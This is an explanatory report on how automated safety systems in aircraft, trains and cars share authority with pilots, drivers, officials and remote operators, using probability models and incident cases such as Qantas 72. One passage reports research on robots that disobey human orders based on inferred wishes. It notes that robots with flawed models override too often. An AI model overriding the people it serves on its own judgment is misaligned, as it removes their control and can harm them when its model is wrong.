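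The 38% figure probably makes pilots look worse than they are. The study first checked each aircraft eight seconds after the advisory. A pilot in level flight who takes the permitted five seconds to react needs another 3.1 seconds to reach the required rate of descent, and so can narrowly fail the check despite responding correctly. Radar updates every four seconds add further error. Results improved markedly at 12 seconds, but pilots were still flying almost a third of the advisories incorrectly, which is a poor record for a last defence against collision.

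Most of these failures could not have repeated Überlingen exactly, because in 84% of the encounters only one aircraft received an advisory. They still reduced safety. Michalski and Drozdowski found that aircraft passed farther apart vertically when pilots followed the advisory correctly. They did not investigate why pilots disobeyed, so their results don't show whether an airline should change its training or its equipment.

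One answer is to let the autopilot fly the advisory, as Airbus's AP/FD TCAS function does. If the autopilot is on, it makes the climb or descent itself. If it is off, the flight director, a guidance symbol on the pilot's display, shows how far to raise or lower the nose. Pilots keep final authority over the autopilot because they can disconnect it, but when it is on, they no longer have to react before the aircraft climbs or descends.

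The experimental evidence for automatic responses is encouraging but mixed. In *Pilot compliance to TCAS resolution advisories* (Pritchett and Fleming, 2013), pilots complied fully in 68% of runs. Training helped, but changes to the traffic display made no significant difference. An automatic response increased full compliance overall but greatly reduced compliance with advisories to climb through the other aircraft's altitude. Anyone approving such a function should ask for separate results on crossing manoeuvres.

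### Police, firefighters and remote operators

Driverless cars need a different ranking from aircraft. TCAS outranks the controller because it has more recent information about the vertical gap between two aircraft, but a firefighter at a crash may know about a gas leak that a car's sensors cannot detect. The 1968 Vienna Convention requires national law to put the instructions of officials directing traffic above signs, signals and traffic rules. A driverless car should follow that order, except that it should refuse to drive into anything it detects, because an officer waving it forward may not have seen a cyclist beside it.

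California's rules mostly concern how emergency workers reach the company. Since 1 July 2026, Assembly Bill 1777 has required companies operating cars without a human driver on board to keep a dedicated telephone line for emergency officials and to equip each car with a two-way voice link to a remote human operator. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles requires companies to answer emergency officials' calls within 30 seconds. Officials can also send an emergency geofencing message, which marks an area on a map, and the company must direct its fleet to leave or avoid that area within two minutes.

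Two minutes is reasonable for keeping cars away from a wildfire, but too long for an officer standing in front of a car. California gives less detail on how a car should weigh a hand signal against its own assessment of the road. In December 2025, a car operated by Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, carried passengers through a police stop in downtown Los Angeles while a suspect lay on the ground nearby. A human driver would probably have understood from the scene that the police wanted traffic to stay out, but a car needs a learned component to make that inference.

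Remote operators pose a different problem because they may see less than the car's sensors detect. Waymo describes its remote agents as advisers whose suggestions the car can reject. In Austin in January 2026, a Waymo car correctly stopped for a school bus and sent a remote agent a query about whether the bus's warning signals were active. The agent wrongly answered no, and the car drove past the bus, according to preliminary findings from the US National Transportation Safety Board.

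A second agent could check such answers, but confirmation takes time. On 20 December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco disabled traffic lights across much of the city. Waymo's cars can treat a dead light as a four-way stop, but some sent confirmation requests to remote agents. Waymo said the surge of requests created a backlog, and some cars blocked traffic while they waited. It is therefore better to reserve a second confirmation for the few answers where a mistake could kill someone, such as permission to pass a school bus, and to let the cars handle dead lights themselves.

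Authentication should also depend on the harm a false instruction could cause. Anyone can buy a reflective vest, and a camera cannot check a badge. A false order to stop usually delays a car by only a few minutes, although a criminal could use one to trap a passenger, whereas a false order to cross a red light could cause a fatal crash. A car should therefore stop on weak evidence but need stronger evidence before it breaks a traffic rule.

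California law does not set a complete order of precedence, but the order below would suit a driverless taxi there. If two officials disagree, the car stays where it is, as long as that is safe, and connects them to the remote operator.

| Rank | Source | How the car authenticates it | What the source can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The car's own collision avoidance | Internal checks that its sensors are working and agree | Stop or steer the car to avoid an imminent collision, whatever anyone has ordered |
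| 2 | Police officer or firefighter at the scene | Cameras recognise the uniform, gesture and emergency vehicles; if in doubt, the remote operator speaks to the official over the voice link | Stop the car at once; send it past a signal or out of its lane, slowly, once recognition is confident or the operator has confirmed the order |
| 3 | Emergency geofencing message | The company verifies the sending agency, then sends the car a digitally signed command | Make the car leave or avoid an area, unless an official at the scene directs otherwise |
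| 4 | Traffic signals and road rules | Cameras, compared with a stored map | Govern the car unless a higher source directs otherwise |
| 5 | Remote operator | Personal login, encrypted link and a time stamp, so that the car rejects old commands | Stop the car or explain a scene it cannot interpret; release it from a legally required stop only if a second operator agrees |
| 6 | Passenger | The account that booked the ride, or a button inside the car | Request a stop or a new destination, within the limits set by the other sources |

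## Choosing between a warning and an override

Even if a collision avoidance system has authority over everyone on board, its designer still has to choose how it responds. When a driver fails to brake for a car ahead, the system can warn the driver to brake or brake itself. *Authority and Responsibility in Human-Machine Systems* (Inagaki and Sheridan, 2012) compares these options with a short probability model. The model depends only on how often the computer and the driver respond correctly, so it applies to both rule-based and learned systems.

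A driver can make two kinds of mistake. The driver may omit a necessary action, for example by not braking when the car ahead slows sharply, or may start a harmful action, such as moving into the next lane while a faster car approaches from behind. An override corrects the omission by braking and prevents the harmful action by blocking the steering.

### When the driver fails to brake

The computer first judges whether the traffic is unsafe. If so, it checks whether the driver is braking and intervenes only if not. In the formulas, U means that the traffic really is unsafe, S that it is safe, NA that the driver is taking no action, and IA that the driver initiates the necessary action after a warning. Quotation marks show the computer's judgement, so P("U"|U) is the probability that the computer judges the traffic unsafe when it is unsafe.

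When the traffic is unsafe and the driver is not braking, the probability of preventing an accident is:

With a warning: P("U"|U) × P("NA"|NA) × P(IA|warning)

With automatic braking: P("U"|U) × P("NA"|NA)

Suppose the computer is right 99% of the time in both judgements and drivers respond properly to 70% of warnings. Warnings would then prevent 69% of these accidents, and automatic braking would prevent 98%. European airline pilots did little better than 70% with their collision-avoidance advisories, so this is not a pessimistic assumption.

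Automatic braking always does at least as well as a warning from the same sensors, because the probability that a driver responds to the warning cannot exceed 1. However, this proof covers only dangerous moments and assumes that braking always prevents an accident.

When traffic is safe and the driver is rightly not braking, both systems activate wrongly with the same probability, P("U"|S) × P("NA"|NA). Inagaki and Sheridan note that needless braking is more harmful than a needless warning, because the car behind may hit the vehicle. They do not quantify the harm of either error or how often traffic is safe. Since traffic is safe almost all the time, those figures could reverse the result.

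The computer could reduce wrong activations by waiting to collect more data. But waiting harms a warning more than an override, because it uses up the time the driver needs to react. This is a reason to warn early and override late. *Driver Override for Safety-Critical Vehicles and Networks* (Atkins, 2009) proposes such a sequence for aircraft and cars. The person keeps authority until the risk becomes grave, receives a warning if there is time, and loses control only for as long as the system needs to restore a safe state.

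### When the driver starts a dangerous lane change

For a lane change, the computer must first infer that the driver is about to steer, perhaps from frequent glances at the side mirror, and then check whether the next lane is clear. Inagaki and Sheridan compare a warning with hard protection, in which the car ignores the driver's steering for a while, and soft protection, in which the steering wheel becomes stiffer.

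If A means that the driver is starting the lane change and BO that the driver breaks it off, the probabilities of preventing an accident are:

With hard protection: P("A"|A) × P("U"|U)

With soft protection: P("A"|A) × P("U"|U) × P(BO|soft protection)

With a warning: P("A"|A) × P("U"|U) × P(BO|warning)

Hard protection again prevents the most accidents. If the lane is actually clear, warnings, soft protection and hard protection all interfere with the same probability, P("A"|A) × P("U"|S). A driver can ignore a wrong warning or push through soft protection, but hard protection blocks a lane change that was safe and may have been necessary.

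The computer can also be wrong about what the driver intends. A car can measure whether its driver is pressing the brake, but it has to predict whether the driver is about to change lanes. A wrong prediction may do no harm if the system only stiffens the wheel, because a driver who isn't turning it won't feel the resistance. If the system also sounds an alert, the same error causes a false alarm.

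Measurements from the 2000s show that inferences about a driver's mind can be unreliable. *Human Monitoring-Based Driving Support* (Itoh) describes an algorithm that used eye movements to detect when drivers in a simulator were distracted by mental arithmetic. In the four drivers whose results the paper reports, the algorithm detected 59% to 88% of the distracted periods and raised false alarms in 5% to 17% of the others. The arithmetic shortened some drivers' glances and lengthened others', so the algorithm needed different settings for different people. Another method, using the pulse at the ear, had detected only half of one driver's distracted episodes after 30 seconds. Current sensors may be much better, but a designer should measure their error rates on many drivers before relying on them.

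Inagaki (2008), in *Smart Collaboration Between Humans and Machines Based on Mutual Understanding*, distinguishes a system's authority to act for a person who cannot from its authority to stop a person who wants to act. He sees no serious objection to designs that use the first, but calls the second controversial. The distinction is useful because a driver who fails to brake has often not noticed the danger, while one who starts to steer has usually made a decision, possibly for a reason the computer has missed.

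### How likely the danger must be

To decide whether an override is worth its risks, a designer has to compare the harm it prevents with the harm it causes. Let p be the probability that the danger is real, given everything the computer has measured. Let L be the harm that a correct override averts, and C the harm that a wrong override causes. Overriding averts an expected harm of p × L and causes an expected harm of (1 − p) × C. The system should therefore override, if the only alternative is to do nothing, when:

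p > C / (C + L)

If L is 100 times C, the threshold is 1/101, or 0.99%. An override can therefore be justified even when the danger is probably not real, as long as a wrong activation does much less harm than the accident would.

Even when a detector is very accurate, the probability that an alarm is real can be below the 1% threshold. Suppose a danger requiring an override exists in 1 of every 100,000 checks, and the detector catches 99% of these dangers and raises a false alarm in 0.1% of safe checks. In 100 million checks, it will catch 990 of 1,000 dangers and raise about 100,000 false alarms. The probability that any one alarm is real is 990 divided by about 101,000, or 0.98%, just under the threshold. If each wrong override does one unit of harm and each correct override averts 100, the system causes about 100,000 units of harm and averts 99,000.

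The designer can improve this by requiring a second check, such as a radar confirming what a camera has detected. In the table, the second check has the same error rates as the first, and the system overrides only if both agree. In the last row, the second check repeats 10% of the first one's false alarms, perhaps because the same metal sign triggers both. Missed detections remain independent.

| Illustrative system | Correct overrides per 100 million checks | Missed dangers | Wrong overrides | Probability that an alarm is real |
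|---|---|---|---|---|
| One check | 990 | 10 | 100,000 | 0.98% |
| Two fully independent checks | 980 | 20 | 100 | 91% |
| Two checks that share 10% of false alarms | 980 | 20 | 10,000 | 8.9% |

If the two checks are fully independent, the second removes 99.9% of the wrong overrides and misses only ten more dangers. If they share a tenth of their false alarms, wrong overrides are a hundred times as common as with independent checks. The system with shared false alarms still comfortably exceeds the 0.99% threshold. But if a wrong override did a tenth as much harm as the accident, the threshold would be 9.1% and that system would fall just short.

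Inagaki and Sheridan also assume independence, but between the computer's judgements of the traffic and of the driver. A designer should test that assumption too, because low sun, for example, might blind both the road-facing and driver-facing cameras.

The formula for the threshold compares an override with doing nothing, but the system can usually warn instead. Let r be the share of warnings to which people respond successfully, and W the harm of a false warning. An override is then better than a warning when:

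p > (C − W) / (C − W + (1 − r) × L)

With r at 70%, W at a hundredth of C, and L still 100 times C, this threshold is 3.2%. The single check in the example should therefore only warn, while either pair of checks could override. But about 99% of the single check's warnings would be false, and drivers might learn to ignore them. If their response rate fell to 20%, the threshold would drop to 1.2%. The best choice depends partly on how drivers have reacted to earlier false alarms.

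### How often the danger occurs

The rate of real danger is probably the hardest figure to obtain, because serious conflicts are rare and many go unrecorded. In the single-check example, doubling the rate to 1 in 50,000 raises the probability that an alarm is real to 1.9%, while halving the original rate to 1 in 200,000 lowers it to 0.49%. The threshold of 0.99% lies between these values, so misjudging the rate by a factor of two can reverse the decision. The rate may also differ between a motorway and a city street, or between two airlines flying different routes.

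A designer also has to define what counts as one check. If a computer checks the road ten times a second and raises false alarms in 0.1% of checks, it will produce one every 100 seconds on average, which would make the car undrivable. Consecutive camera images are also nearly identical, so ten agreeing images are much weaker evidence than ten independent observations. It is safer to measure error rates per encounter, such as one approach to a slower car. These rates are part of the evidence designers need to set triggers for systems in service.

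### What the person knows and the sensors do not

The two-state model also fails when the computer correctly detects one danger but the driver is escaping a worse one. *機械はヒューマンエラー事故を防止できる？* (Inagaki, 2018), a Japanese essay on whether machines can prevent accidents caused by human error, gives the example of a full fuel tanker that suddenly brakes just ahead. The driver cannot stop in time and tries to change lanes, but hard protection blocks the steering because another car is approaching from behind. The computer has judged the other lane correctly, but changing lanes may be the less dangerous choice. Better detection of cars in the other lane would not help, because the system needs to compare the two collisions.

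The AI paper *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) gives a more general account of when a machine should disobey. It models a person who gives orders and a robot that chooses whether to follow them. Both want the same outcome, but only the person knows exactly what it is. A learned component in the robot infers what the person wants from the orders so far. The robot then chooses the action that best serves those inferred wishes, even if the latest order was different.

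Milli and colleagues define the robot's autonomy advantage as the expected extra value of its chosen action over the action the person ordered:

Δ = E[R(robot's action) − R(person's order)]

Here R is the value of an action to the person and E is the expected, or average, result. A robot that always obeys has an advantage of zero. Milli and colleagues prove that the advantage of an ideal robot with a correct model is never negative, and is positive unless the person always gives the best possible order. The robot can learn what the person generally wants from a long series of orders, then recognise a single order that doesn't fit and may be a mistake. They say in their introduction that a self-driving car should let its owner take over if the car is going too fast in snow, but should not let a child switch it to manual driving by accident.

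The robot loses this guarantee when its model is wrong. In simulations with ten possible actions, Milli and colleagues removed from the robot's model some of the features that mattered to the person. The robot disobeyed too often and could do worse than one that always obeyed. When they added irrelevant features instead, the robot became more obedient and still outperformed one that always obeyed. A car that cannot recognise a tanker's sudden stop resembles the robot with missing features, because the gaps in its model can make it confident.

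They also proposed that the robot detect such a gap by obeying every order for an initial period and counting how many would make no sense under any set of wishes its model allows. If there are too many, it keeps obeying. In simulations with a trial period of ten orders, this robot did better than one without this check when features were missing, and equally well when none were.

Before enabling an emergency braking override, a manufacturer could test it in cars with experienced drivers, without letting it brake, and record when it would have intervened. If those drivers repeatedly and safely did something the system would have blocked, the system's model is probably missing something.

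The theory has limits as a guide to vehicle safety. It treats human mistakes as random, but a driver who never checks the blind spot makes the same mistake every time. It assumes a shared goal, so it does not cover a hostile pilot. Most of the analysis also assumes that each choice leaves the next situation unchanged, but a climb can use up speed that an aircraft needs for its next manoeuvre. Milli and colleagues conclude that machines should eventually decide for themselves when to obey, but err on the side of obedience until their models are more reliable.

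How much a designer should defer to the user also depends on the user's training. Billings held that the user almost always knows more about the state of the world than the machine does. Inagaki replied in 2008 that this depends on the field, since airline pilots train continually and ordinary drivers usually get no training after they are licensed. This difference supports stronger overrides in cars, but it doesn't improve the cars' sensors.

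### Experiments with drivers

Simulator experiments suggest that automatic action prevents more accidents than a warning when the computer is right. Inagaki, Itoh and Nagai (2007) compared warnings, automatic action and no assistance in *Support by Warning or by Action*. Warnings and automatic action both helped, and drivers accepted automatic action as long as it could not surprise them. According to Inagaki and Sheridan, warnings were not effective enough when drivers disregarded them. Drivers readily accepted automatic braking but did not fully accept hard protection against a lane change, although this protection prevented more accidents than a warning.

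Inagaki and Sheridan suggest that people accept a machine doing what they failed to do, but dislike being stopped from doing what they want. The experiments could not test this fully because the computer never made a mistake. Drivers might be less willing to accept automatic braking after it had stopped them needlessly on a motorway.

Soft protection lets drivers correct the machine's mistakes, but it also lets them repeat their own. Inagaki, Itoh and Nagai (2008) found in *Driver Support Functions under Resource-Limited Situations* that both warnings and soft protection helped drivers. However, warnings sometimes failed to keep drivers safe, and drivers who reasoned incorrectly under uncertainty could undo the benefit of soft protection.

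Muslim and Itoh, in *Design and Evaluation of Adaptive Collision Avoidance Systems*, measured how drivers' ability to resist a system's steering affects collisions. Forty drivers, in four groups of ten, each faced four dangerous lane changes in a simulator. The group without assistance collided in 27 of its 40 runs. The group that received a sound and a stiffer steering wheel, which drivers could overpower, collided in 10. The group whose car disconnected the steering wheel and steered itself had no collisions. The fourth group had five collisions with an adaptive system, which took over the steering only when the other car was in the blind spot and otherwise stiffened the wheel. All three systems were rule-based, and no group received only a warning.

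An earlier experiment with 48 drivers gave a very different result. Those systems could detect only cars in the blind spot, so they could not detect two of the three hazards. In one, a fast car approached from farther back. In the other, the car ahead stopped suddenly just after the driver or the system had abandoned a lane change. Drivers collided in 39 of 96 runs with the stiffer wheel and 43 of 96 with automatic steering. Removing the driver's control therefore produced no apparent benefit when the system could not detect most of the hazards. In Pritchett and Fleming's experiment with pilots, the advantage of automatic action also disappeared in crossing manoeuvres.

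### How drivers adapt

People change their behaviour as they get used to an override, so results from a first encounter may not last. Muslim and Itoh also tested 42 drivers once a week over a month. On the first day, without assistance, the drivers collided in 77 of 168 runs. With the adaptive system, they collided in 26 on the second day and, after practical training, in 8 on the third and none on the fourth. *Long-Term Evaluation of Drivers’ Behavioral Adaptation to an Adaptive Collision Avoidance System* (Muslim and Itoh, 2021), a fuller account of the study, reports that the drivers' trust in the system and understanding of it also improved with practice and training. However, no comparison group practised without the system, so some of the later improvement may have come from familiarity with the same four hazards.

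Drivers can also pay less attention because they expect the car to save them. Inagaki (2011), in *To What Extent May Assistance Systems Correct and Prevent ‘Erroneous’ Behaviour*, reports that this concern led manufacturers in Japan to introduce automatic emergency braking to reduce collision damage rather than to avoid collisions. Inagaki doubts that drivers would rely on such a system so heavily, because they rarely see it work, it acts for only a few seconds, and they would have no time to correct it if it failed. They would be risking their lives without gaining any useful free time.

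His argument covers only the seconds when the system is braking. A driver who believes the car will brake may look at a phone for the whole journey, gaining a lot of free time even if the system never activates. If many drivers did this, they would fail to brake in dangerous moments more often. Each alarm would then be more likely to be real, so the threshold calculation would favour automatic braking even more strongly, although the roads might be no safer than before the system was introduced.

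## Limiting what a pilot or driver can command

Some systems enforce a limit throughout the journey, whereas a collision warning or an emergency brake reacts to one danger at a time. An airliner's computers can limit the angle at which its wings meet the air from take-off to landing, and a train's computer can brake whenever the driver exceeds the permitted speed. Because the designer sets these limits in advance, the computer can enforce them without inferring what the pilot or driver intends, but it must accurately measure how close the vehicle is to the limit.

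### How flight envelope protection works

An aircraft's flight envelope is the range of speeds, angles and loads within which it stays controllable and structurally sound. Flight envelope protection is rule-based software that keeps the aircraft inside that range. It works on fly-by-wire aircraft, in which the pilot's stick sends electrical signals to computers and the computers move the control surfaces. On an Airbus A330, the process has four steps:

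1. Three vanes on the fuselage measure the angle of attack, which is the angle of the wing to the oncoming air. Other sensors measure speed, bank and load factor, the ratio of lift to weight, which people on board feel as g.
2. The computers compare the three angle-of-attack values 25 times a second. They reject a source that differs too much from the middle value for more than a second.
3. A control law, the set of formulas that converts stick movements into control-surface movements, works out what the pilot is asking for. In normal flight, pulling the stick back requests a higher load factor.
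4. If the request would take the aircraft past a limit, the computers move the surfaces less than the pilot asked, or move them the other way.

As an aircraft slows, its wing needs a larger angle of attack to produce the same lift. Once the angle passes a threshold, the pilot uses the stick to command an angle of attack, up to the permitted maximum, instead of a load factor. On some Airbus models, including the A321neo XLR, a related function called alpha floor also advances the throttles automatically at a preset angle, as the FAA describes in its special conditions for that aircraft.

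The caps on bank and load factor are connected, because an aircraft needs a load factor of 1/cos φ to hold its height in a turn at bank angle φ. That is 2 g at 60 degrees and about 2.5 g at 66 degrees. Airbus caps the load factor at 2.5 g with the flaps up and the bank at 67 degrees, so the bank limit is roughly the steepest angle at which the load limit allows a level turn. To keep these limits from being too tight on the Airbus A350, the FAA required that pilots still be able to reach 66 degrees of bank with the flaps up and 60 with them down.

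### Airbus's hard limits and Boeing's soft ones

Boeing's 777, its first fly-by-wire airliner, protects against many of the same dangers, but with soft limits. In *Boeing B-777*, the Boeing engineer Bartley (2001) calls this "envelope protection" as opposed to "envelope limiting". If the pilot banks too steeply, an actuator pushes back on the control wheel.

| | Airbus A330 | Boeing 777 |
|---|---|---|
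| Angle of attack | Stays below the stall even with the stick fully back | Control column becomes heavier and shakes, but the pilot can stall the aircraft |
| Load factor | +2.5 to −1 g with flaps up; +2 to 0 g with flaps extended | No cap; can exceed 4 g in some conditions |
| Bank | 67° at most | Wheel resists beyond about 35° |
| Pitch | 30° nose up to 15° nose down | No cap |
| High speed | Settles 16 knots above the maximum operating speed with the stick fully forward | Column becomes heavier above the maximum operating speed |
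| Switch to remove the protections | No approved one | Guarded switch on the overhead panel |

Boeing wanted the 777 to behave the way pilots expected from their training and experience. Bartley explains that pilots can feel from the extra force that they are leaving the normal envelope, but can still do so. *Safety in Avionics* (Evans, 1999) reported Airbus's argument that hard limits let pilots get the most out of the aircraft more consistently, with less risk of overstressing it. With these limits, a pilot who suddenly sees a mountain ahead can pull the stick fully back without having to judge how hard to pull.

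When Airbus replaced the traditional control column with a sidestick, it may also have left itself little choice in how to limit pilots' commands. *Pilot Authority and Aircraft Protections* (Rogers, 1999), a paper for the US pilots' union, cites unpublished research suggesting that increasing resistance works poorly on a small sidestick.

Rogers and other union pilots tested both designs in simulated escapes from terrain. With the stick pulled fully back, an A330 set up for landing lost 35 feet and returned to its starting height in 5.3 seconds. With the gentler pull that US airlines then taught, it lost 75 feet and took 7.8 seconds. A 777 lost 50 feet with a sharp pull and 67 feet with a gentler one. The pilots found no distinct advantage for either aircraft in these prescribed pulls, but they reached their targets faster and more consistently in the Airbus.

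They still preferred soft limits, sharing Billings's concern about situations the designers had not foreseen. Rogers calls this a subjective judgement. The tests could not settle it because they covered terrain escapes, which the designers had foreseen. The tests also involved only a few pilots flying two aircraft of different sizes and weights.

Rogers's best example of an unforeseen situation comes from the F-16 fighter, which also had hard limits. Its designers had not predicted a kind of deep stall in which the limits left the pilot too little control to recover. Pilots could only eject until engineers added a manual override. Rogers also cites a China Airlines Boeing 747 that fell out of control over the Pacific in 1985 and exceeded its design load as the crew pulled out of the dive. With a 2.5 g cap, the plane would have needed more height to recover, but limits on bank and pitch might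 have prevented the dive.

The case for exceeding 2.5 g also depends on how much load the structure can take. Regulations require a 50% margin above the design load, so the structure must withstand 3.75 g. Rogers calculates that an A320 designed to withstand 3.75 g at 169,750 pounds would generate the same total lift at 4.9 g if it weighed 130,000 pounds. He acknowledges that engineering analysis does not support using that figure. He proposes keeping Airbus's limits as the default and adding a button to remove them, so that a pilot about to hit the ground can risk bending the aircraft to avoid a crash.

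Accident statistics support protection in general but don't show whether hard or soft limits are better. Airbus' *Safety innovation 7 flight envelope protection* (2023) claims that loss-of-control accidents have fallen by 89% in the latest generations of airliners with such systems. Those aircraft also have better displays and other improvements. Airbus lists the 777 among the aircraft with envelope protection. A US industry safety programme, summarised in SKYbrary's *SE040*, likewise recommends bank and low-speed protection in new designs using "hard or soft limits".

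### What happens when sensors disagree

With three sensors, a computer can identify one bad reading by comparing it with the other two. If the remaining two later disagree, the computer cannot determine which is right. Airbus says its protections remain available after any single system failure, but that some or all can be lost after certain combinations of failures. The aircraft then changes from "normal law" to a simpler control law, usually "alternate law", and the pilot can stall it. Boeing's 777 also drops its protections in what Bartley calls Secondary mode, for example after losing all air data.

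Removing a hard limit is sensible when the computer no longer has a reliable measurement to apply it to, but the pilots then lose the protection just when their instruments are confusing them. On 1 June 2009, ice blocked the airspeed probes of an Air France A330 over the Atlantic. The autopilot disconnected, the flight controls switched to alternate law, and one of the pilots pulled the nose up until the aircraft stalled. The same pull would not have stalled it in normal law. All 228 people on board died.

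Comparing three sensors also fails if two are wrong in the same way, because the system will reject the one that is right. Airbus's engineers identified this possibility when they developed the A330, but accepted it because they considered a simultaneous failure "extremely improbable", which in certification means less than once in a billion flight hours.

### Qantas flight 72

On 7 October 2008, a Qantas A330 was cruising at 37,000 feet off Western Australia when one of its three air data units began sending brief false values, or spikes. Two minutes later, the nose dropped abruptly. The captain pulled back immediately, but the aircraft did not respond for about two seconds. The drop threw almost everyone who was not wearing a seat belt to the ceiling. It injured at least 110 of the 303 passengers and nine of the 12 crew. Twelve people were seriously injured.

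The Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB) explained the cause in *In-flight upset, 154 km west of Learmonth, WA* (2011). For most measurements, the computers used the middle of three values. They treated the angle of attack differently because two of the three vanes were close together on the right side of the fuselage. If the aircraft flew slightly sideways, both could give the same wrong reading, making the middle value wrong even though the left vane was correct.

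The computers therefore averaged the values from sensor 1 on the left and sensor 2 on the right. If either value jumped away from the middle of the three sensors' values, the computers ignored both and used the last good average for 1.2 seconds. A single short spike would have ended by then, and the computers accepted one new sample without comparing it with the third sensor.

On this flight, a second spike was present when the 1.2 seconds ran out. Simulations showed a false reading of 50.6 degrees from sensor 1 and a correct reading of 2.3 degrees from sensor 2, which average about 26 degrees. The computers responded as they would to an imminent stall. The angle-of-attack protection moved the elevators 4 degrees, and a function that counters a tendency to pitch up at high speed added 6 more. A second, milder pitch-down followed within three minutes.

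The design allowed for two kinds of sensor error: a lasting error, which the computers would reject, and an isolated spike, which they would ignore. It could not handle spikes 1.2 seconds apart. Peer reviews, a safety assessment and simulations during development did not reveal this limitation.

The ATSB knew of no other such pitch-down in 28 million flight hours on the A330 and the related A340. The rate was therefore about 3.6 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, within the range that certification allowed for a "hazardous" failure. The system had met its numerical safety target despite a serious flaw in its logic. Airbus redesigned the algorithm so that wrong data from any one unit could not affect it, according to the ATSB's *Safety issue* (2011).

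The original design did limit the danger near the ground. Below 500 feet, the angle-of-attack protection activated only after the reading had exceeded the limit for two seconds. The computers rejected a faulty source after one second, so the same kind of spike could not have triggered the protection.

### Lufthansa flight 1829

A small false reading can trigger a protection. On 5 November 2014, a Lufthansa A321 took off from Bilbao in the rain with 109 passengers. Within ten minutes, one of its angle-of-attack sensors had stuck at 4.2 degrees and another at 4.6, according to the Aviation Safety Network's *Serious incident Airbus A321-231 D-AIDP, Wednesday 5 November 2014*. Both values were plausible, and because they nearly matched, they could outvote the working third sensor.

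The stuck readings did no harm at first. But a wing stalls at a smaller angle of attack as the aircraft approaches the speed of sound, so the computers lower their threshold as the Mach number rises. Near the top of the climb, the threshold fell below the stuck readings, and the computers pushed the nose down. Lowering the nose would normally have reduced the measured angle and ended the command, but the vanes could not move.

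The descent could also make the problem worse. According to a safety warning quoted in the pilots' forum thread *OEB Alpha Prot*, an increase in Mach number during the descent lowers the threshold further. The computers then keep pushing the nose down, and in the worst case the pilot cannot stop them even by pulling the stick fully back.

The crew stopped the descent after about a minute, near 27,000 feet, having lost 4,000 feet, but the protection remained active. It had no switch of its own, so they had to disable working equipment to end it. Germany's accident investigators reported that the crew switched off two of the three air data units, which put the flight controls into alternate law (BFU, 2015).

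The failed assumption was that two sensors would not stick at similar values on the same flight. Sensors of the same type, exposed to the same rain and cold, can easily fail together. This had happened in November 2008, when water left in two angle-of-attack sensors after a rinse froze during an A320 flight near Perpignan, as the Flight Safety Foundation recounts. The crew deliberately slowed down to check the low-speed protection, which did not activate correctly, and the aircraft stalled and crashed, killing all seven on board. On the Lufthansa flight, the same kind of fault caused a protection to activate when it should not have.

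A third identical sensor offers little protection against ice. A better check would compare the vanes with an angle estimated from other measurements, such as the aircraft's speed, weight and acceleration. An assessor should also ask what happens if a sensor stays at a believable value while flight conditions change. (The Boeing 737 MAX function that pushed the nose down was more vulnerable still, because it used only one sensor at a time.)

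The stall is still a good candidate for a hard limit, because physics determines where it begins and an airline pilot almost never has a good reason to enter one. The remaining difficulty is measuring how close the aircraft is to stalling.

### Trains that brake for the driver

A hard limit is easier to justify on a train because the system can usually bring it to a safe stop. The European Train Control System (ETCS) is rule-based. Beacons between the rails, and on many lines a radio link, tell the train how far it may go and how fast. An onboard computer then calculates the highest speed from which the train can still stop in time. If the train can slow down at a steady rate a, its speed at distance d from the stopping point must not exceed:

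v = √(2ad)

A train that slows by 0.5 metres per second every second can travel at up to about 114 km/h one kilometre from its stopping point. The real calculation also allows for gradients, measurement errors and the time the brakes take to act.

ETCS warns the driver before it intervenes. Where the permitted speed is 110 km/h or lower, the warning comes at 4 km/h above it, and the system can apply the normal brakes at 5.5 km/h above and the emergency brakes at 7.5 km/h. These small margins work because the train receives the limit from the signalling system and measures its own position and speed quite precisely.

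Drivers sometimes have to pass a stop signal, for instance when the signal has failed. The driver first gets permission from the signaller, so the decision is not left to one person under pressure. The driver then selects an override on the display, and ETCS enforces a much lower speed.

A crash in Spain shows what can happen without such a limit. In July 2013, a train entered a curve near Santiago de Compostela at more than twice the permitted 80 km/h and derailed, killing about 80 people. ETCS covered much of the line but not the curve, and the operator had disabled its onboard equipment on that type of train.

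In the United States, Congress required a similar system, Positive Train Control, after a 2008 collision near Los Angeles killed 25 people. It must prevent collisions between trains, derailments caused by speeding, entry into work zones without permission and movement through a wrongly set switch. By the end of 2020, it was operating on all 57,536 route miles where the law required it. By then, the National Transportation Safety Board had investigated more than 150 accidents since 1969 that it believed such a system could have prevented. Those accidents killed more than 300 people.

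That is an estimate of what the system could have prevented, not a comparison of accident rates before and after its introduction. Positive Train Control also does little to prevent collisions with people on the track or cars on level crossings, which account for most US railway deaths. In 2010, the Federal Railroad Administration estimated that the system would cost about 20 times the value of its safety benefits. A hard limit can be technically sound and still save fewer lives than spending the same money elsewhere.

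### Speed limiters in cars

Since July 2024, all new cars sold in the European Union have had intelligent speed assistance, which usually identifies the speed limit by combining a map with a camera and a learned component that recognises signs. Identifying the limit is often difficult because signs may be dirty, temporary or meant for another lane, and maps go out of date. The manufacturer can choose whether the system responds with a sound, a vibration, a stiffer accelerator pedal or an automatic reduction in power when the car exceeds the limit. The driver can override any of these by pressing the accelerator and can switch the system off until the next start.

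To pass the EU's road test, a car needs to identify the speed limit correctly over only about 90% of the distance. That is accurate enough for a system that reminds the driver of the limit, but a system that enforced it could hold a car to 50 km/h on a motorway because the camera had read a sign on the exit road.

A system that drivers can override will prevent fewer crashes than one they cannot. In 2005, researchers Oliver Carsten and Fraser Tate estimated that advice about fixed speed limits would reduce injury crashes in Britain by 10%, and that a limiter drivers could not override would reduce them by 20%. They based these predictions on the relationship between speed and crashes, and assumed that every car had the system and the correct speed limits.

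Some US states are applying stricter limits to drivers with a record of dangerous speeding. Since July 2026, Virginia courts have been able to order speed limiters for people convicted of driving over 100 mph. From 2029, Washington State will require limiters for certain drivers whose licences it has suspended for speeding. These devices use satellite positioning and a database of speed limits, so they are rule-based.

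The sensing is not much better than in an ordinary car, but a person who would otherwise lose their licence may accept an occasional wrong limit in return for being able to drive to work. The state also has evidence that this driver ignores warnings. Even so, Washington's law lets the driver exceed the limit up to three times a month, which allows for emergencies without permitting habitual speeding.

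### Pressing the wrong pedal

A driver who means to brake but presses the accelerator usually presses it harder when the car speeds up. UN Regulation 175, in force since June 2025, covers systems that limit this acceleration when a stationary or slow-moving car is close to an obstacle. These systems restrict the driver's command, whereas emergency braking responds to an obstacle whether or not the driver has pressed a pedal.

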